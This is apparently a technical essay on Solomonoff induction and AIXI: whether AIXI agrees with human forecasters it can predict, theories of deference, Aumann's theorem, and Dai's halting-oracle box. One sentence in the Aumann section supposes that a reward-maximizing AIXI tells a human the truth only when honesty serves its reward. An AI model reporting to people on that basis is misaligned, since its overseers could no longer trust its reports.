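Someone who thinks of hypotheses as worlds will instead picture a world containing one human and nothing else. AIXI's observations in that world are her words, so the hypothesis predicts only what she says. AIXI may predict that she will announce an 80 percent chance of rain, but it makes no forecast about rain itself, because this world cannot produce rain as an observation. If AIXI did observe rain, the hypothesis would have given it probability 0, and Bayes's rule would fail as before.

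To make this hypothesis usable in a world with weather, someone has to add a rule for what follows the announcement. The probability of an announcement a followed by weather b is then a product:

ν(a, b | h) = ν(a | h) · ν(b | h, a)

The first factor is the probability of the human's words, and the second is the probability of the weather given those words. A complete model of the human fixes the first factor but leaves the second open. After she announces an 80 percent chance of rain, one program might give rain a probability of 0.8, another 0.3 because its weather forecast doesn't depend on hers, and a third 0.2 because it models her as reliably wrong. All three can predict her words equally well. If one of them is the only hypothesis, AIXI's forecast of rain will be that program's 0.8, 0.3 or 0.2 forever, by the same four steps as before. The identity still holds, but AIXI agrees with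 the whole program, and the human is only part of it.

The predictor ν_H contains a rule of this kind by definition. A program for it needs a model of the human's reasoning, code that presents AIXI's history to that model in a form she could understand, and code that reads her answer as the probability of the next observation. The last piece may take few bits compared with the model of the human, and participants in the thread tended to take it for granted.

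One commenter under *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* described how the data could give weight to the human's forecasts. He wrote that the universal prior is about the observation-predicting algorithms that agents run. If such an agent rewards and punishes AIXI according to her own anticipations, a program that computes those anticipations will gain more and more weight. This is plausible because AIXI observes the rewards, and the human's forecasts determine them. But a program can gain this weight by predicting only the rewards. AIXI could learn to report a 0.8 chance of rain whenever the human would, because she rewards that answer, while its own mixture gives rain a probability of 0.3. The training makes AIXI good at predicting the human, but it produces agreement about rain only if her forecasts also predict the weather well.

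### Building the human into the machine

An agent with the class {ν_H} is, strictly speaking, not AIXI, because AIXI uses a universal mixture. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) defines a universal mixture as one that gives a positive weight to every hypothesis in the full class. The weights sum to at most 1 and every other hypothesis has a positive weight, so the weight of ν_H must be less than 1.

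The human hypothesis can have any weight that leaves some for other hypotheses. Wood and colleagues prove that the mixture definition and the random-bits definition are equivalent, so choosing the universal machine amounts to choosing the weights. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) gives a version of this result in which the list of hypotheses stays fixed and only their weights vary, so no choice of machine removes the human's rivals.

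A simple machine can give the human's distribution, ν_H, most of the prior weight. It reads its input until it reaches a 0 or has read seven 1s. After seven 1s, it passes the rest of the input to an ordinary universal machine. After a 0, it uses the rest as a source of random numbers to generate observations with the human's probabilities. The probability that random input starts with seven 1s is 1/128, so ν_H has a prior weight of at least 127/128, or about 0.992. The machine is still universal, because it can run any program of the ordinary machine with seven 1s in front of it. By dominance, its mixture's total log loss is never more than seven bits above that of the ordinary mixture.

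*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* gives the general rule in a short lemma. If ξ is any universal mixture, ρ is any hypothesis in the class, and q and q′ are positive fractions that sum to at most 1, then qξ + q′ρ is also a universal mixture. Setting ρ = ν_H and q′ = 0.999 gives the human at least 99.9 percent of the initial belief. The lemma's main use in the paper is to build priors that force AIXI to follow a chosen policy, which concerns actions rather than predictions. According to the same paper, nobody has found a natural choice of universal machine and no answer is in sight. The theory therefore provides no principle for rejecting the machine with the human built in, odd as it looks.

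Hutter's account of subjective priors suggests how such a weight might be reasonable. One can start from an objective prior, update it explicitly on all of one's past experience, and use the posterior as the new prior. A prior weight of 0.992 on a human would then represent a long record in which her forecasts had beaten nearly all the alternatives. Building that weight into the machine assumes she has such a record without checking it.

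Even with this large prior weight, a human who forecasts badly soon falls behind. Suppose the program that always predicts 0 takes ten bits on the ordinary machine, and so 17 on the new one. If AIXI then sees only zeros, this program gains a factor of ten with each zero on a human who keeps giving a 1 probability 0.9. The program's prior weight is 2^(-17), about 1/131,000, so it overtakes her at the sixth zero. Each bit added to the prefix halves the weight of all her rivals, so keeping her ahead for one more zero takes between three and four more bits, and no finite prefix keeps her ahead forever.

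The reply therefore shows that a mixture can hold a human's forecasts as its own. The match is exact if she is the only hypothesis, and as close as one likes over any fixed number of observations if she has enough prior weight, provided she never gives probability 0 to what happens. But the remark it answered claimed only that AIXI's ability to predict her predictions does not by itself bring agreement, and this remains true of any program that models her as a speaker. Whether the full AIXI would agree with her depends on how her forecasts compare with those of every other program on the data it receives, and that comparison is impossible when she is the only hypothesis.

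## When does AIXI predict a human correctly and still disagree?

AIXI predicts a human correctly and still disagrees with her when it can learn the pattern in her statements, but some program forecasts the events she talks about better than she does. AIXI can then be almost certain that she will say "80 percent" while assigning the event itself a probability of 50 percent.

The commenter who complained of a lost "level of indirection" was thinking of an agent that works out what the human will say and concludes that she is mistaken. The reply was that the agent's forecast is just the weighted average of the programs' outputs, so there is no further step at which the agent could accept or reject those outputs.

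Two programs can contain the same model of a human and differ on whether to adopt her forecast. Suppose AIXI receives her forecast of a coin toss and then sees the toss. When she says "80 percent tails", the predictor ν_H gives tails a probability of 0.8. The speaker program uses her number only to predict her words, and gives tails 0.5. AIXI's forecast is a weighted average of its programs' forecasts whichever of these two has more weight, so the fact that it is an average doesn't settle whether AIXI agrees with her.

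### Agreement as deference

One participant under *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* thought that part of the dispute would vanish if someone spelled out what "believe" means. The agent would learn to trust the black box's answers, and in that sense it would believe them. The same idea gives a usable definition of agreement with a human. AIXI defers to her about an event if, for every number r that she might announce,

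P(event | history, the human says r) = r

Here P is AIXI's mixture, and the history is everything AIXI observed before she spoke. AIXI's probability becomes r when it learns that she says r.

The condition must hold for every r because two forecasts can match by coincidence. If she says a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, and AIXI already knows the coin is fair, both forecasts are 0.5, but AIXI's would have been 0.5 whatever she said.

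### A gambler and a fair coin

Suppose the human thinks tails becomes "due" after three heads in a row. Before each toss of a fair coin, she announces an 80 percent chance of tails if the last three tosses were heads, and 50 percent otherwise. AIXI sees each announcement and then the toss.

A single program can express both her rule and a fair coin, so AIXI's class of hypotheses includes the true source of the data, and AIXI's forecasts converge to the true probabilities. After three heads, the true probability that she says "80 percent" is 1, and the true probability of tails is 1/2. So the same theorem guarantees that AIXI will predict her answer correctly and disagree with it.

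AIXI can learn her rule quickly. Suppose the rule takes 20 more bits to write down than a program that treats each announcement as an even chance between "50" and "80". Every announcement doubles the odds in favor of the rule, so after 30 announcements the odds are 2^10, or about a thousand to one.

Only the tosses that follow three heads change the odds between ν_H and the speaker program, because both predict the announcements equally well. On those tosses, ν_H has a log loss of 0.32 bits if tails comes up and 2.32 bits if heads does, an average of 1.32. The speaker program's loss is always 1 bit. Over 100 such tosses, the difference shifts the odds against ν_H by about 32 bits, a factor of roughly five billion. The standard deviation is 10 bits, so the shift could be smaller if tails comes up unusually often. Three heads in a row precede about one toss in eight, so this takes around 800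 tosses in total.

If these were the only two programs and they started with equal weight, AIXI would at first assign tails a probability of 0.65 after three heads. Once it had seen ten tosses that followed three heads, split evenly between heads and tails, that probability would fall to 0.53. After twenty such tosses, also evenly split, it would be 0.503.

Hearing the gambler speak doesn't change AIXI's mind either. Let p be the probability AIXI gives, before she speaks, to her saying 80 percent. Its forecast of tails at that point is an average over what she might say:

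P(tails | h) = p · P(tails | h, she says 80%) + (1 − p) · P(tails | h, she says something else)

Hearing her say 80 percent can therefore change AIXI's forecast by at most 1 − p, where p is the probability AIXI gave to her saying it. If AIXI was 99 percent sure she would say it, its forecast can move by at most 0.01. The better AIXI predicts what a human will say, the less it can learn from hearing her say it. If AIXI predicts her perfectly and agrees with her, its forecast was already 80 percent before she spoke.

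### A human who has inspected the coin

Now suppose someone tosses a new coin each time. Half the coins land tails 80 percent of the time and half land heads 80 percent of the time. AIXI cannot tell the two kinds apart, but the human inspects each coin before the toss and correctly announces whether the chance of tails is 80 or 20 percent.

AIXI now gives each of her announcements a probability of about 1/2 and loses about one bit on each. Before she speaks, it also gives tails 0.5, as it did with the fair coin, but here it does so because it doesn't know which way the coin is biased. Her announcement supplies that information. A commenter in the thread used a magician's coin to make a similar distinction. Someone who gives heads 0.5 after watching a thousand tosses should barely change that estimate after a few more heads, while someone who knows only that the coin is biased should change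 it a lot.

A program that uses her stated probability as its forecast has an average log loss of 0.72 bits per toss, compared with 1 bit for a program that ignores her. If the first program is 15 bits longer, it overtakes the second after about 54 tosses. AIXI then defers to her, and its forecasts approach 0.8 when she says 80 percent and 0.2 when she says 20 percent.

A long enough good record can persuade AIXI that the human isn't just lucky. Another commenter doubted this, because she might have been extraordinarily lucky. For the first 50 or so tosses, AIXI's weights favor luck. After 20 tosses her lead is only about 5.6 bits, not enough to make up the 15 bits of extra length. After 100 tosses it is about 28 bits, and the odds against luck are around 7,000 to 1, though AIXI never rules luck out.

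The next table compares four people who say "80 percent tails", after AIXI has had enough data to learn how each person's forecasts relate to the outcomes. The three inspectors also say "20 percent" half the time, with the corresponding results. The last column gives the average extra log loss from using the person's number instead of AIXI's forecast.

| Who says "80 percent tails" | How often tails follows | AIXI's forecast before she speaks | AIXI's forecast after | Extra loss from adopting her number (bits per toss) |
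|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gambler | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| A calibrated inspector | 80% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 |
| An overconfident inspector | 65% | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| An inspector who has it backwards | 20% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

When the inspector's probabilities are backwards, AIXI reverses them and forecasts as well as it does with the calibrated inspector's. It therefore relies on her forecasts even though it disagrees with them.

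### What it takes to treat someone as an expert

Philosophers have studied conditions for deference like the one used here since at least the 1980s. Under the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984, your probability for something now should be r on the supposition that your later probability for it will be r. Haim Gaifman generalized the idea in 1988 by treating as an expert any source whose probabilities you would adopt if you learned them. *Deference Done Right* lists several candidates, including highly rational agents, objective chances and your own future opinions.

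AIXI satisfies van Fraassen's principle automatically because it updates by Bayes's rule. In the earlier example with two coins, AIXI's first forecast of heads was 0.55. After one toss, the forecast becomes 0.568 if the coin lands heads and 0.528 if it lands tails. The average of these, weighted by AIXI's probabilities for the two outcomes, is again 0.55. Bayes's rule doesn't relate AIXI's forecasts to a human's in this way, so AIXI defers to the human's forecasts only if the data support doing so.

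In 2004, Ned Hall distinguished two reasons to defer to someone. A database expert knows things you don't, while an analyst expert is better at judging what the evidence supports. The calibrated inspector is a database expert because she has seen the coin. The gambler has seen only what AIXI has seen, so she could only be an analyst expert, but she judges evidence poorly.

Once AIXI can reliably predict what a good analyst will say, her announcements give it no new information, and it accounts for her skill through the weight it assigns to ν_H. She can still surprise AIXI while it is learning how she thinks. For example, a meteorologist's first forecasts may reflect years of weather that AIXI never observed, but this makes her a database expert as well as an analyst, with her past observations as the database.

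The reflection principle fails for experts who doubt their own expertise, whom *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls modest. Suppose a human's probability for tails is 80 percent, but she is only 90 percent sure that this is her probability. When AIXI supposes that her probability is 80 percent, it must be certain of that under the supposition. But if it also adopted all her opinions, it would be only 90 percent sure, which is a contradiction. The definition used here avoids this problem because it applies only to the toss, not to her opinions about herself.

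A popular fix is to adopt the opinions the expert would have if she learned what her own opinions were. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too weak. In their example, the expert always assigns probability 0.8 to the false one of two possibilities. If she learned her own opinions, she could work out which possibility was true, so someone can defer to her under the revised principle. But anyone who bet on her actual opinions would always choose the wrong side.

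They propose instead that deferring to someone means preferring to make any decision with her probabilities rather than your own. They prove that this is equivalent to always expecting her estimates to be at least as accurate as yours, on any reasonable measure of accuracy. You can defer in this sense without matching her numbers. *Local Trust* describes a forecaster who is overconfident when she says 75 percent. Before hearing her forecast, you would still do well to hand the decision over to her.

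Suppose an inspector says "20 percent tails" for half of the coins, and tails follows 20 percent of the time. She says "70 percent" for a quarter, where tails follows 65 percent of the time, and "90 percent" for the last quarter, where it follows 95 percent of the time. Tails comes up on half of all tosses, so AIXI assigns it a probability of 0.5 before she speaks. If a ticket paying 1 on tails costs 0.68, AIXI would decline it based on its own 0.5 and gain nothing. The inspector would buy whenever she said 70 or 90 percent. She would lose an average of 0.03 per ticket when she said 70 and gain an average of 0.27 when she said 90, for an average gain of 0.06 per toss over all tosses.

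Her probabilities do at least as well as AIXI's 0.5 at every other ticket price too, so AIXI would rather use them than its own for bets about tails. But when AIXI hears her say 70 percent, its forecast becomes 0.65. It defers to her in the sense of Dorst and colleagues without agreeing with her number. It can also avoid the losing purchases and gain 0.0675 per toss by waiting to hear her forecast and correcting for her overconfidence.

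The overconfident inspector in the table fails even this weaker test. At a price of 0.70, she would buy whenever she said 80 percent and lose an average of 0.05 each time, while AIXI would not buy because its probability was only 0.5.

### Why Aumann's theorem doesn't force agreement

The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have the same prior and their posterior probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know the two numbers, both know that the other knows them, and so on. Even if AIXI and the gambler discussed their forecasts until they were common knowledge, the theorem would not require them to agree unless they had the same prior.

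AIXI and the gambler disagree because they have different priors. They have seen the same tosses, so if they had started from the same prior and updated by Bayes's rule, they would already have the same forecast. The gambler breaks no law of probability by expecting runs to end, because her rule is a coherent probability distribution over sequences of tosses. It gives four heads in a row a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/5, or 1/40, compared with 1/16 for a fair coin. AIXI's forecast of 0.5 for tails and her forecast of 0.8 could become common knowledge without giving either of them a reason to change.

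The calibrated inspector is closer to the case Aumann considered. If she and AIXI shared a prior that included her honesty and her skill at inspecting coins, AIXI would learn from her announcement everything relevant she had seen, and both would give 0.8.

A common prior is hard to justify even between two versions of AIXI, since the prior's weights depend on the choice of universal machine. Common knowledge is also hard to achieve, because the human cannot compute AIXI's forecast and AIXI would have to tell her. AIXI chooses its statements, like all its actions, to maximize expected reward, so she could rely on what it told her only if an honest report served that goal.

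Different priors don't have to produce lasting disagreement. Suppose the gambler were 99 percent confident that tails becomes due and left 1 percent for a fair coin. Each toss that follows three heads would add, on average, about 0.32 bits of evidence against her theory, so after about 21 such tosses she would think the fair coin more likely. The original gambler's disagreement with AIXI lasts only because her rule never changes. With an event that happens once, such as a particular election, there may be too little evidence for AIXI and a human to reach agreement, even if both learn from it.

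### Is reproducing a belief the same as holding it?

Someone might object that AIXI cannot predict the gambler so well without believing what she believes. A sufficiently detailed model of her reproduces each step of her reasoning, from seeing three heads to inferring that tails is due and arriving at 80 percent. If her belief consists in reasoning this way, the model contains the belief, and the model is part of AIXI.

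This objection depends on what determines which computation a system is performing. Rapaport (2015), in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, asks whether we can characterize an algorithm by its internal procedure alone, or whether we also have to mention its purpose and its relation to the outside world. If the internal procedure is enough, the gambler and the model of her do the same thing, and the objection looks strong.

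*The algorithm isn't doing X, it's just doing Y* defends the criterion that an algorithm does a task if someone could accomplish the task by using it. A calculator adds numbers because a person who wants a sum can get one from it. This criterion doesn't support the objection, because a person who could get the gambler's forecasts from the model could also get the opposite forecasts from another of AIXI's programs. For the next toss, the class contains programs that give tails 0.8, 0.2 and any other computable probability. If containing a program were enough for holding its forecast, AIXI would hold all of these forecasts at once, and calling one of them AIXI's belief would not distinguish it from the others.

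AIXI's belief about tails is the probability it assigns to tails, so the gambler's output affects that belief only if it changes this probability. If the last step of the gambler's modeled reasoning gave 70 percent instead of 80, the forecast of tails in ν_H would fall from 0.8 to 0.7. In the speaker program, the forecast of her words would change, but the forecast of tails would stay at 0.5. Both programs reproduce her reasoning in full, but only ν_H uses it to forecast the coin. Similarly, a teacher can follow a pupil's faulty proof line by line and correctly predict the wrong answer without believing it.

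The objection is right that AIXI never discards the gambler's opinion completely, because her predictor keeps a positive weight. With the two programs from the example, after 100 evenly split tosses, her 0.8 raises AIXI's forecast of tails by less than one ten-billionth.

A detailed enough simulation of a person might also have beliefs of its own, and the simulated person would then expect tails. That could matter morally, but AIXI's forecast would still be 0.5.

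### Davidson on interpretation and agreement

Donald Davidson gave a different argument for agreement, claiming from the 1970s that we cannot understand a speaker unless we take most of her beliefs to be true. An interpreter who meets an unknown language has to work out what the speaker means and what she believes at the same time, using only what she says and when she says it. Assuming that she is mostly right makes this possible, and philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. We should therefore doubt any translation that makes her wrong about nearly everything.

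The inspector who has it backwards says "80 percent tails" exactly when the coin favors heads. She may be misjudging the coins, but a charitable interpreter would consider whether she uses "tails" to mean heads, in which case she and AIXI agree completely. We could find out by listening to her describe coins that have already landed. She is using the word unusually if she calls a visible head "tails", but if she names it correctly, she is wrong about the bias. AIXI gives tails a probability of 0.2 under either interpretation, and it can forecast the tosses accurately before the evidence favors either one.

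AIXI also tends to reach the broad agreement Davidson described without assuming it. Suppose a human reports each coin toss correctly 99 percent of the time. A program that predicts her reports from the tosses has a log loss of about 0.08 bits per report, while one that treats her reports as random has a loss of 1 bit. Over a thousand reports the difference is about 920 bits, so programs that model her as mostly right about what she sees soon have nearly all the weight. If AIXI then didn't see a toss and she told it the result, it would almost certainly believe her.

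Davidson went further in the 1980s and imagined an interpreter who knows everything about the world and about what would lead a speaker to accept any sentence. He argued that even this interpreter would find the speaker largely correct. After enough data, AIXI comes close to having the second kind of knowledge, since it can predict what the speaker will say. But a speaker who is largely correct can still be wrong about what follows three heads. The gambler and AIXI agree that there is a coin, that it has just landed heads three times and that it will land heads or tails next. Without this agreement, there would be little reason to read her 80 percent and AIXI's 50 percent as conflicting answers to the same question.

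## Can AIXI share a belief that its hypotheses cannot state?

AIXI can come to expect the same observations that a person expects because of a belief its hypotheses cannot state, but it cannot assign a probability to the belief itself. The example behind the LessWrong dispute is the belief that a sealed box is a halting oracle. No program can reproduce a halting oracle's answers, so none of AIXI's hypotheses simulates a world that contains one.

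### The aliens' box

Dai (2005) posted the story, *is induction unformalizable?*, to a mailing list he ran. Aliens contact Earth and explain that some laws of physics are uncomputable. They sell sealed boxes that can tell whether any given program halts, answering one question an hour. They provide a free sample on condition that nobody opens it. Scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong, and people get ready to buy boxes for their families. The artificial intelligence that protects Earth from interstellar fraud then forbids the sale. Its universal prior gives halting oracles zero probability, so it attributes the sample's perfect record to chance.

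Dai concluded that the formal theory doesn't fully capture what people mean by induction, because people would stop rejecting uncomputable phenomena if they saw enough evidence. Hal Finney, another member of the list, defended the machine's conclusion. He argued that if we really accept the universal prior, the aliens must be cheating, and that imagining a genuine oracle is like imagining a formula that is both true and false. That comparison goes too far, because there is no known contradiction in the idea of a device that answers correctly without being a program.

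### What a believer can predict

Someone who trusts the box expects that a program it has labeled endless will still be running whenever she looks. A commenter on Dai's later post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* turned this into a forecasting strategy, which gives programs labeled endless no chance of halting at any step and gives the others a small chance at every step. A program can carry out this strategy because it uses the box's answers without having to reproduce them.

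Suppose that one test program in ten halts within a day. A forecaster who ignores the box gives each program a 90 percent chance of still running after a day. A forecaster who trusts the box gives 100 percent to the programs it labels as never halting, and gains about 0.15 bits on each one. If the trusting strategy takes 50 more bits to write down, it overtakes the other after about 330 such programs, or a few weeks of questions.

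AIXI can even become nearly certain that the box will never fail a test. Its probability for this, given that the box has passed the first n tests, is

P(passes every test | passed the first n) = P(passes every test) / P(passes the first n)

The numerator is positive because the trusting strategy has positive weight and rules out failure. As n grows, the denominator falls towards the numerator, so the ratio approaches 1. The machine in Dai's story was therefore wrong to blame chance, at least if it reasoned as AIXI does.

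The believer can also make more specific forecasts. If the box outputs "halts" for one program and "doesn't halt" for another, she expects "halts" for a third program that runs both and stops as soon as either does. She can also use the box to find out when a program stops. A participant in the 2010 thread described how to ask about a second program that runs the first for i steps, halts if the first has halted by then, and otherwise loops forever. Doubling i until the answer changes and then repeatedly halving the range gives the exact step. For a program that stops after about a million steps, this takes about 40 questions, and she can then announce the step before the program reaches it. But the calculation that turns the box's answers into her announcement is short, and AIXI's class contains programs that perform it.

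She may know very little about the box's next answer. If nobody can work out whether a program halts, she can only guess from how often similar programs halt. Any of her forecasts that a program can compute from what AIXI has seen are already in AIXI's mixture, and dominance limits how much better they can do than AIXI's own.

Dai gave an argument that seems to show that the machine and a human would predict differently. Moshe Looks had asked whether the machine could believe in a box that solves the halting problem for all programs up to some enormous size S. Dai replied that the machine would give this a probability of about 2^(-S), while a human's probability would level off at some positive number as S grew. However large the programs the box had already handled, the machine would give a probability of only 2^(-100) to the box handling programs 100 bits longer.

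The figure comes from Chaitin's Omega, the probability that a program chosen by tossing coins halts. Anyone who knew its first S binary digits could solve the halting problem for programs of up to S bits. They would run all programs in parallel and add 2^(-ℓ) to a total whenever a program of length ℓ halted. Once the total reached the number given by those digits, no other program of S bits or fewer could halt, because it would push the total above Omega. No program much shorter than S bits can print the digits, so a hypothesis that generates all the right answers has a weight of about 2^(-S).

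This is the probability of one particular string of answers, the correct one. The human doesn't know which string is correct either. If she spread her belief over the 2^100 possible strings of the next 100 digits, she would have to give most of them something like 2^(-100). But she is confident that the box's digits will match any that people later work out. That is a relation between two sets of observations, and AIXI can learn it.

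A commenter under *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity*, a 2011 LessWrong post, overlooked this in a variant of the story. The aliens sell a sheet of paper with what they claim are the first thousand digits of Omega. People check a few digits quickly and a few more over the next generations. The commenter thought Solomonoff induction would give the next digit a 50 percent chance of being right, however many earlier digits had proved correct. But if the sheet is part of the history, a short program can predict that each digit people work out will match the one on the sheet.

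Suppose this program is 20 bits longer than one that treats the matches as coin tosses, and that AIXI compares only these two. Suppose also that a human starts out 1 percent confident in the sheet. After ten matches she is 91 percent confident, while AIXI gives the next match a probability of 0.5005. After 30 matches AIXI gives it more than 0.999. The disagreement may last in practice, since people may never manage to check 30 digits of Omega. But it comes from the weights they start with, and would be the same if the digits were computable.

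### Impostors

The box can pass every test the scientists run without being a halting oracle, a problem Finney (2005) raised. If the scientists ask about programs they have already analysed, success might only mean that the aliens have more computing power. They could instead set problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. However, nobody has proved that such problems lack a fast general method, and the aliens might have found one. Dai suggested constructing hard problems backwards from a known solution, but Finney worried that problems made this way might be unusually easy.

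Running the programs doesn't settle whether the box is genuine, because it exposes an error only when the box says a program runs forever and the program then halts. If the box says a program halts, even a century of running can't prove it wrong, since the program may still halt later. A fake box can therefore answer "halts" whenever it is unsure and, if someone asks when, point to a date too distant to wait for.

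Under *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity*, one commenter suggested that aliens who had solved chess could convince us of this through a series of partly random questions, without showing us the solution. Perhaps the owners of an oracle could do something similar. Another commenter explained that they couldn't, because any test we can carry out is a finite computation, and an impostor with a longer finite computation can work through every possible course of questioning to find answers that pass. An impostor able to do that for chess could also solve chess, but no finite amount of computing can solve the halting problem.

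Commenters on *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* discussed an impostor that answers "halts" if a formal system F contains a proof shorter than 3^^^3 bits that a given program halts, and "runs forever" otherwise. (The number 3^^^3 is a tower of powers of 3 about 7.6 trillion levels high.) No computer in our universe could carry out that search, but the impostor's instructions are short, so AIXI gives it a fairly large weight.

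Dai replied with a program that would expose it:

1. The program goes through every proof in F shorter than 3^^^3 bits and lists the programs that these proofs show to halt.
2. It checks whether it is on the list itself.
3. If it is, it loops forever. If it isn't, it halts.

If F proves only true statements, the program can't be on the list, because it would then loop even though F had proved that it halts. So it halts, and F has no proof of this shorter than 3^^^3 bits. A real oracle would answer "halts", while the impostor would answer "runs forever". The scientists only have to ask about the program, and they know the right answer from this argument. They don't have to run it, so it doesn't matter that the search would outlast the universe, as one commenter objected.

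Every impostor has a weakness of this sort because Omega is incompressible. A program that answered correctly for all programs much longer than itself could print more digits of Omega than its length allows. Any impostor must therefore be wrong about some program not much longer than itself, and this impostor is wrong about Dai's program.

To find the example, the scientists must know F or guess a stronger system, and a commenter pointed out that they could never be sure they had. He considered a family of systems, each able to handle the trick when it is used against another, and conceded that a tester who guessed how the family was built could go through its members in turn. But even if the box passed every such test, the scientists might have missed a system. The impostor might also combine a proof system with a rule for tricky cases that happens to cover every program they try.

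The logician Harvey Friedman, who had earlier proposed a similar story about a crystal ball, believed strongly that clever programs and subtle probabilistic arguments could show that the device was genuine. Dai relied on Friedman's opinion and added that if physics allows oracles, building one must at some point be easier than faking one. This reasonably explains why people would be convinced. But it depends on judging which explanation is more likely, because the results support an impostor that passes every test anyone will ever make exactly as much as they support an oracle.

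### Why a stronger language leaves something out

Basing the prior on a more powerful machine only moves the problem up a level. If the hypotheses are programs that can consult a halting oracle, one of them describes the aliens' box. But by Turing's argument, none of these programs can compute which programs of their own kind halt, so the new prior gives zero probability to a box that can. A still more powerful machine would have the same problem.

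Dai had earlier proposed skipping all these levels by measuring complexity in the language of set theory. Each description of an object would add n^(-l) to the object's measure, where n is the number of symbols in the language and l is the length of the description. By 2005 he had found a gap in this proposal too, since it gives zero to a device that decides the truth of every statement in set theory. The language contains no finite description of such a device.

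This follows from a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski. If a sufficiently strong formal language could define truth for its own sentences, it would contain a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. So the language can't define truth for itself or describe a device that recognises its truths. The same holds for any language one might use to write a prior.

Dai's 2009 argument from Berry's paradox reaches a similar conclusion, and he later restated it in terms of dominance. The argument builds a new distribution P′ from any distribution P. For each n, P′ gives probability 1/3^n to the first object to which P gives less than 1/3^^^n. Everything else keeps its probability under P, scaled down to make the total 1. For n = 2, P gives the object less than 1 in 7.6 trillion and P′ gives it 1/9, a difference of about 40 bits. For n = 3, the number of bits is too large to write out. The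 difference grows without bound as n increases, so P does not dominate P′. Dai noted that P′ can be defined in a language at most one level above the one that defines P.

Several commenters under *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* saw no reason to give these objects a higher probability. Solomonoff induction counts only descriptions from which a program could compute the object, and "the first object to which P gives less than 1/3^^^3" need not be such a description. Dai answered that we can't be sure physics would prevent someone from building a device that finds the object and shows it to us. If someone did, a prior that had treated the object as almost impossible would look wrong.

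If the argument is sound, it applies to every prior anyone could write down, so it gives no reason to prefer a rival to Solomonoff's. A participant in the 2010 thread made this objection and said that we have to stop somewhere. Finney had tried to say where in the 2005 thread, writing that it would be absurd to accept every size of infinity up to the 23rd and dismiss the rest as mysticism. Computability at least marks a natural boundary. Dai could accept all this, since he claimed that no fixed formalism reproduces people's willingness to consider the next device up. He has not shown that people consistently consider it, or that doing so would improve their forecasts.

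### A prior over statements

One participant in the 2010 thread proposed assigning prior probabilities to statements in a logical language instead of to programs. A statement's probability would depend on the length of the shortest statement equivalent to it. "This box answers correctly about every program" is a fairly short statement of arithmetic once the language has a symbol for the box's answers, so this kind of prior could give it a positive probability.

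Dai objected that, by Tarski's theorem, no language can finitely describe a device that decides the truth of all that language's sentences, so the device would again get zero probability. The proposer replied that the prior applies to statements, and so to whole classes of possible worlds. A single world that no statement picks out can have zero probability and still be the actual one, just as a dart thrown at a line hits a point that had zero probability of being hit. Every statement that the language can make about the device could still have a positive probability. He added that people who think they are referring to something no language can describe are really referring to a larger class of things.

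This is a good answer to the charge that assigning zero probability means refusing to learn. It also applies to AIXI, which never has to update on an oracle's whole infinite behaviour, only on finite records of the box's answers, all of which have positive probability. Dai still objected that a richer language could always describe something the chosen one could not, so the prior would not be universal. The proposer accepted this limitation and said the language only needs to express whatever the agent cares about.

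It is also unclear how to use the proposal in practice. When Dai asked how someone with a long string of bits could use it to bet on the next one, the proposer said that its use in decisions was part of a larger open problem. In a related exchange, someone asked whether, under a prior based on set theory, the description "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1" should add to the probability of 0 or of 1. The continuum hypothesis is a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms neither prove nor refute. Dai answered that it depends on whether the hypothesis is true. The prior would then have a definite value that no accepted method of proof could reveal. With AIXI's mixture, a computer can at least approach the values from below.

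Yudkowsky was interested in basing induction on a stronger logic, but he doubted that the problem was specific to Solomonoff induction. He argued that in any set of formal languages we can talk about, no language contains the definition of truth for the whole set. Dai agreed that the problem was more general, but he still wanted either a method that gives every such device a positive probability or a principled reason for giving some of them zero. He said that nobody had provided either.

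### The same expectations or the same claim

A reply under *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity* pointed out that "believing" the aliens can mean different things. If it means assigning probabilities to future observations, the log loss bound holds "no matter what strange machinery may hide inside the box". If it means winning more money in games that involve the box, the answer depends on the game.

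The commenter with the sheet of digits agreed but thought something was missing. Each digit is right or wrong, including the hundreds that nobody will ever check. If they are all right, someone who believes the sheet has a more accurate belief than Solomonoff induction, even if she can't win a bet against it. The person who replied preferred to say that Solomonoff induction has beliefs only about future observations, not about the external world.

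Another participant objected that a program can make forecasts by reasoning from a theory that includes abstract claims such as "this box is a halting oracle". This is correct, and the predictor ν_H for a human who believes that claim is such a program.

Still, as with the gambler's opinion about tails, a claim inside a program affects AIXI's beliefs only through the probabilities AIXI assigns to observations. Suppose one program reasons from the claim that the box is an oracle and another from the claim that it is an impostor nobody will expose. If they always give the same forecasts, they contribute the same ν to the mixture, and no observation changes the balance between them. A person can be 90 percent confident that the box is an oracle and 10 percent that it is an impostor, but AIXI's forecasts cannot reflect that difference.

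The same would be true of two computable explanations that always make the same predictions, such as two designs for the gears of a clock that nobody will open. By the standard of shared claims, AIXI therefore lacks many ordinary beliefs as well as exotic ones. One could infer its opinion from the lengths of the two programs, but those lengths are fixed before any evidence arrives.

The person's evidence doesn't distinguish the oracle from the perfect impostor either, so if she updates by Bayes's rule, her odds of nine to one are the odds she started with. Goertzel (2005), in a reply to Dai, went further, arguing that a finite mind should treat "uncomputable" and "uncomputable with the resources I have" as equally probable, since no evidence it could understand would separate them. He is right about the evidence, but the two claims still mean different things. Unlike an oracle, an impostor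 would give a wrong answer to some question that someone could put into words.

Shared expectations are the better standard for a forecaster, because a forecaster can be found wrong only by checking what it expected. By that standard, AIXI can believe in the box as firmly as any computable human can. Dai also wanted to know whether a machine could recognise that its own prior left something out. AIXI can learn to trust the box without ever representing this gap in its prior. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Dai left open whether a machine that approximates Solomonoff induction would nevertheless do as well as any other agent we could build.

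## Can a human win bets against AIXI?

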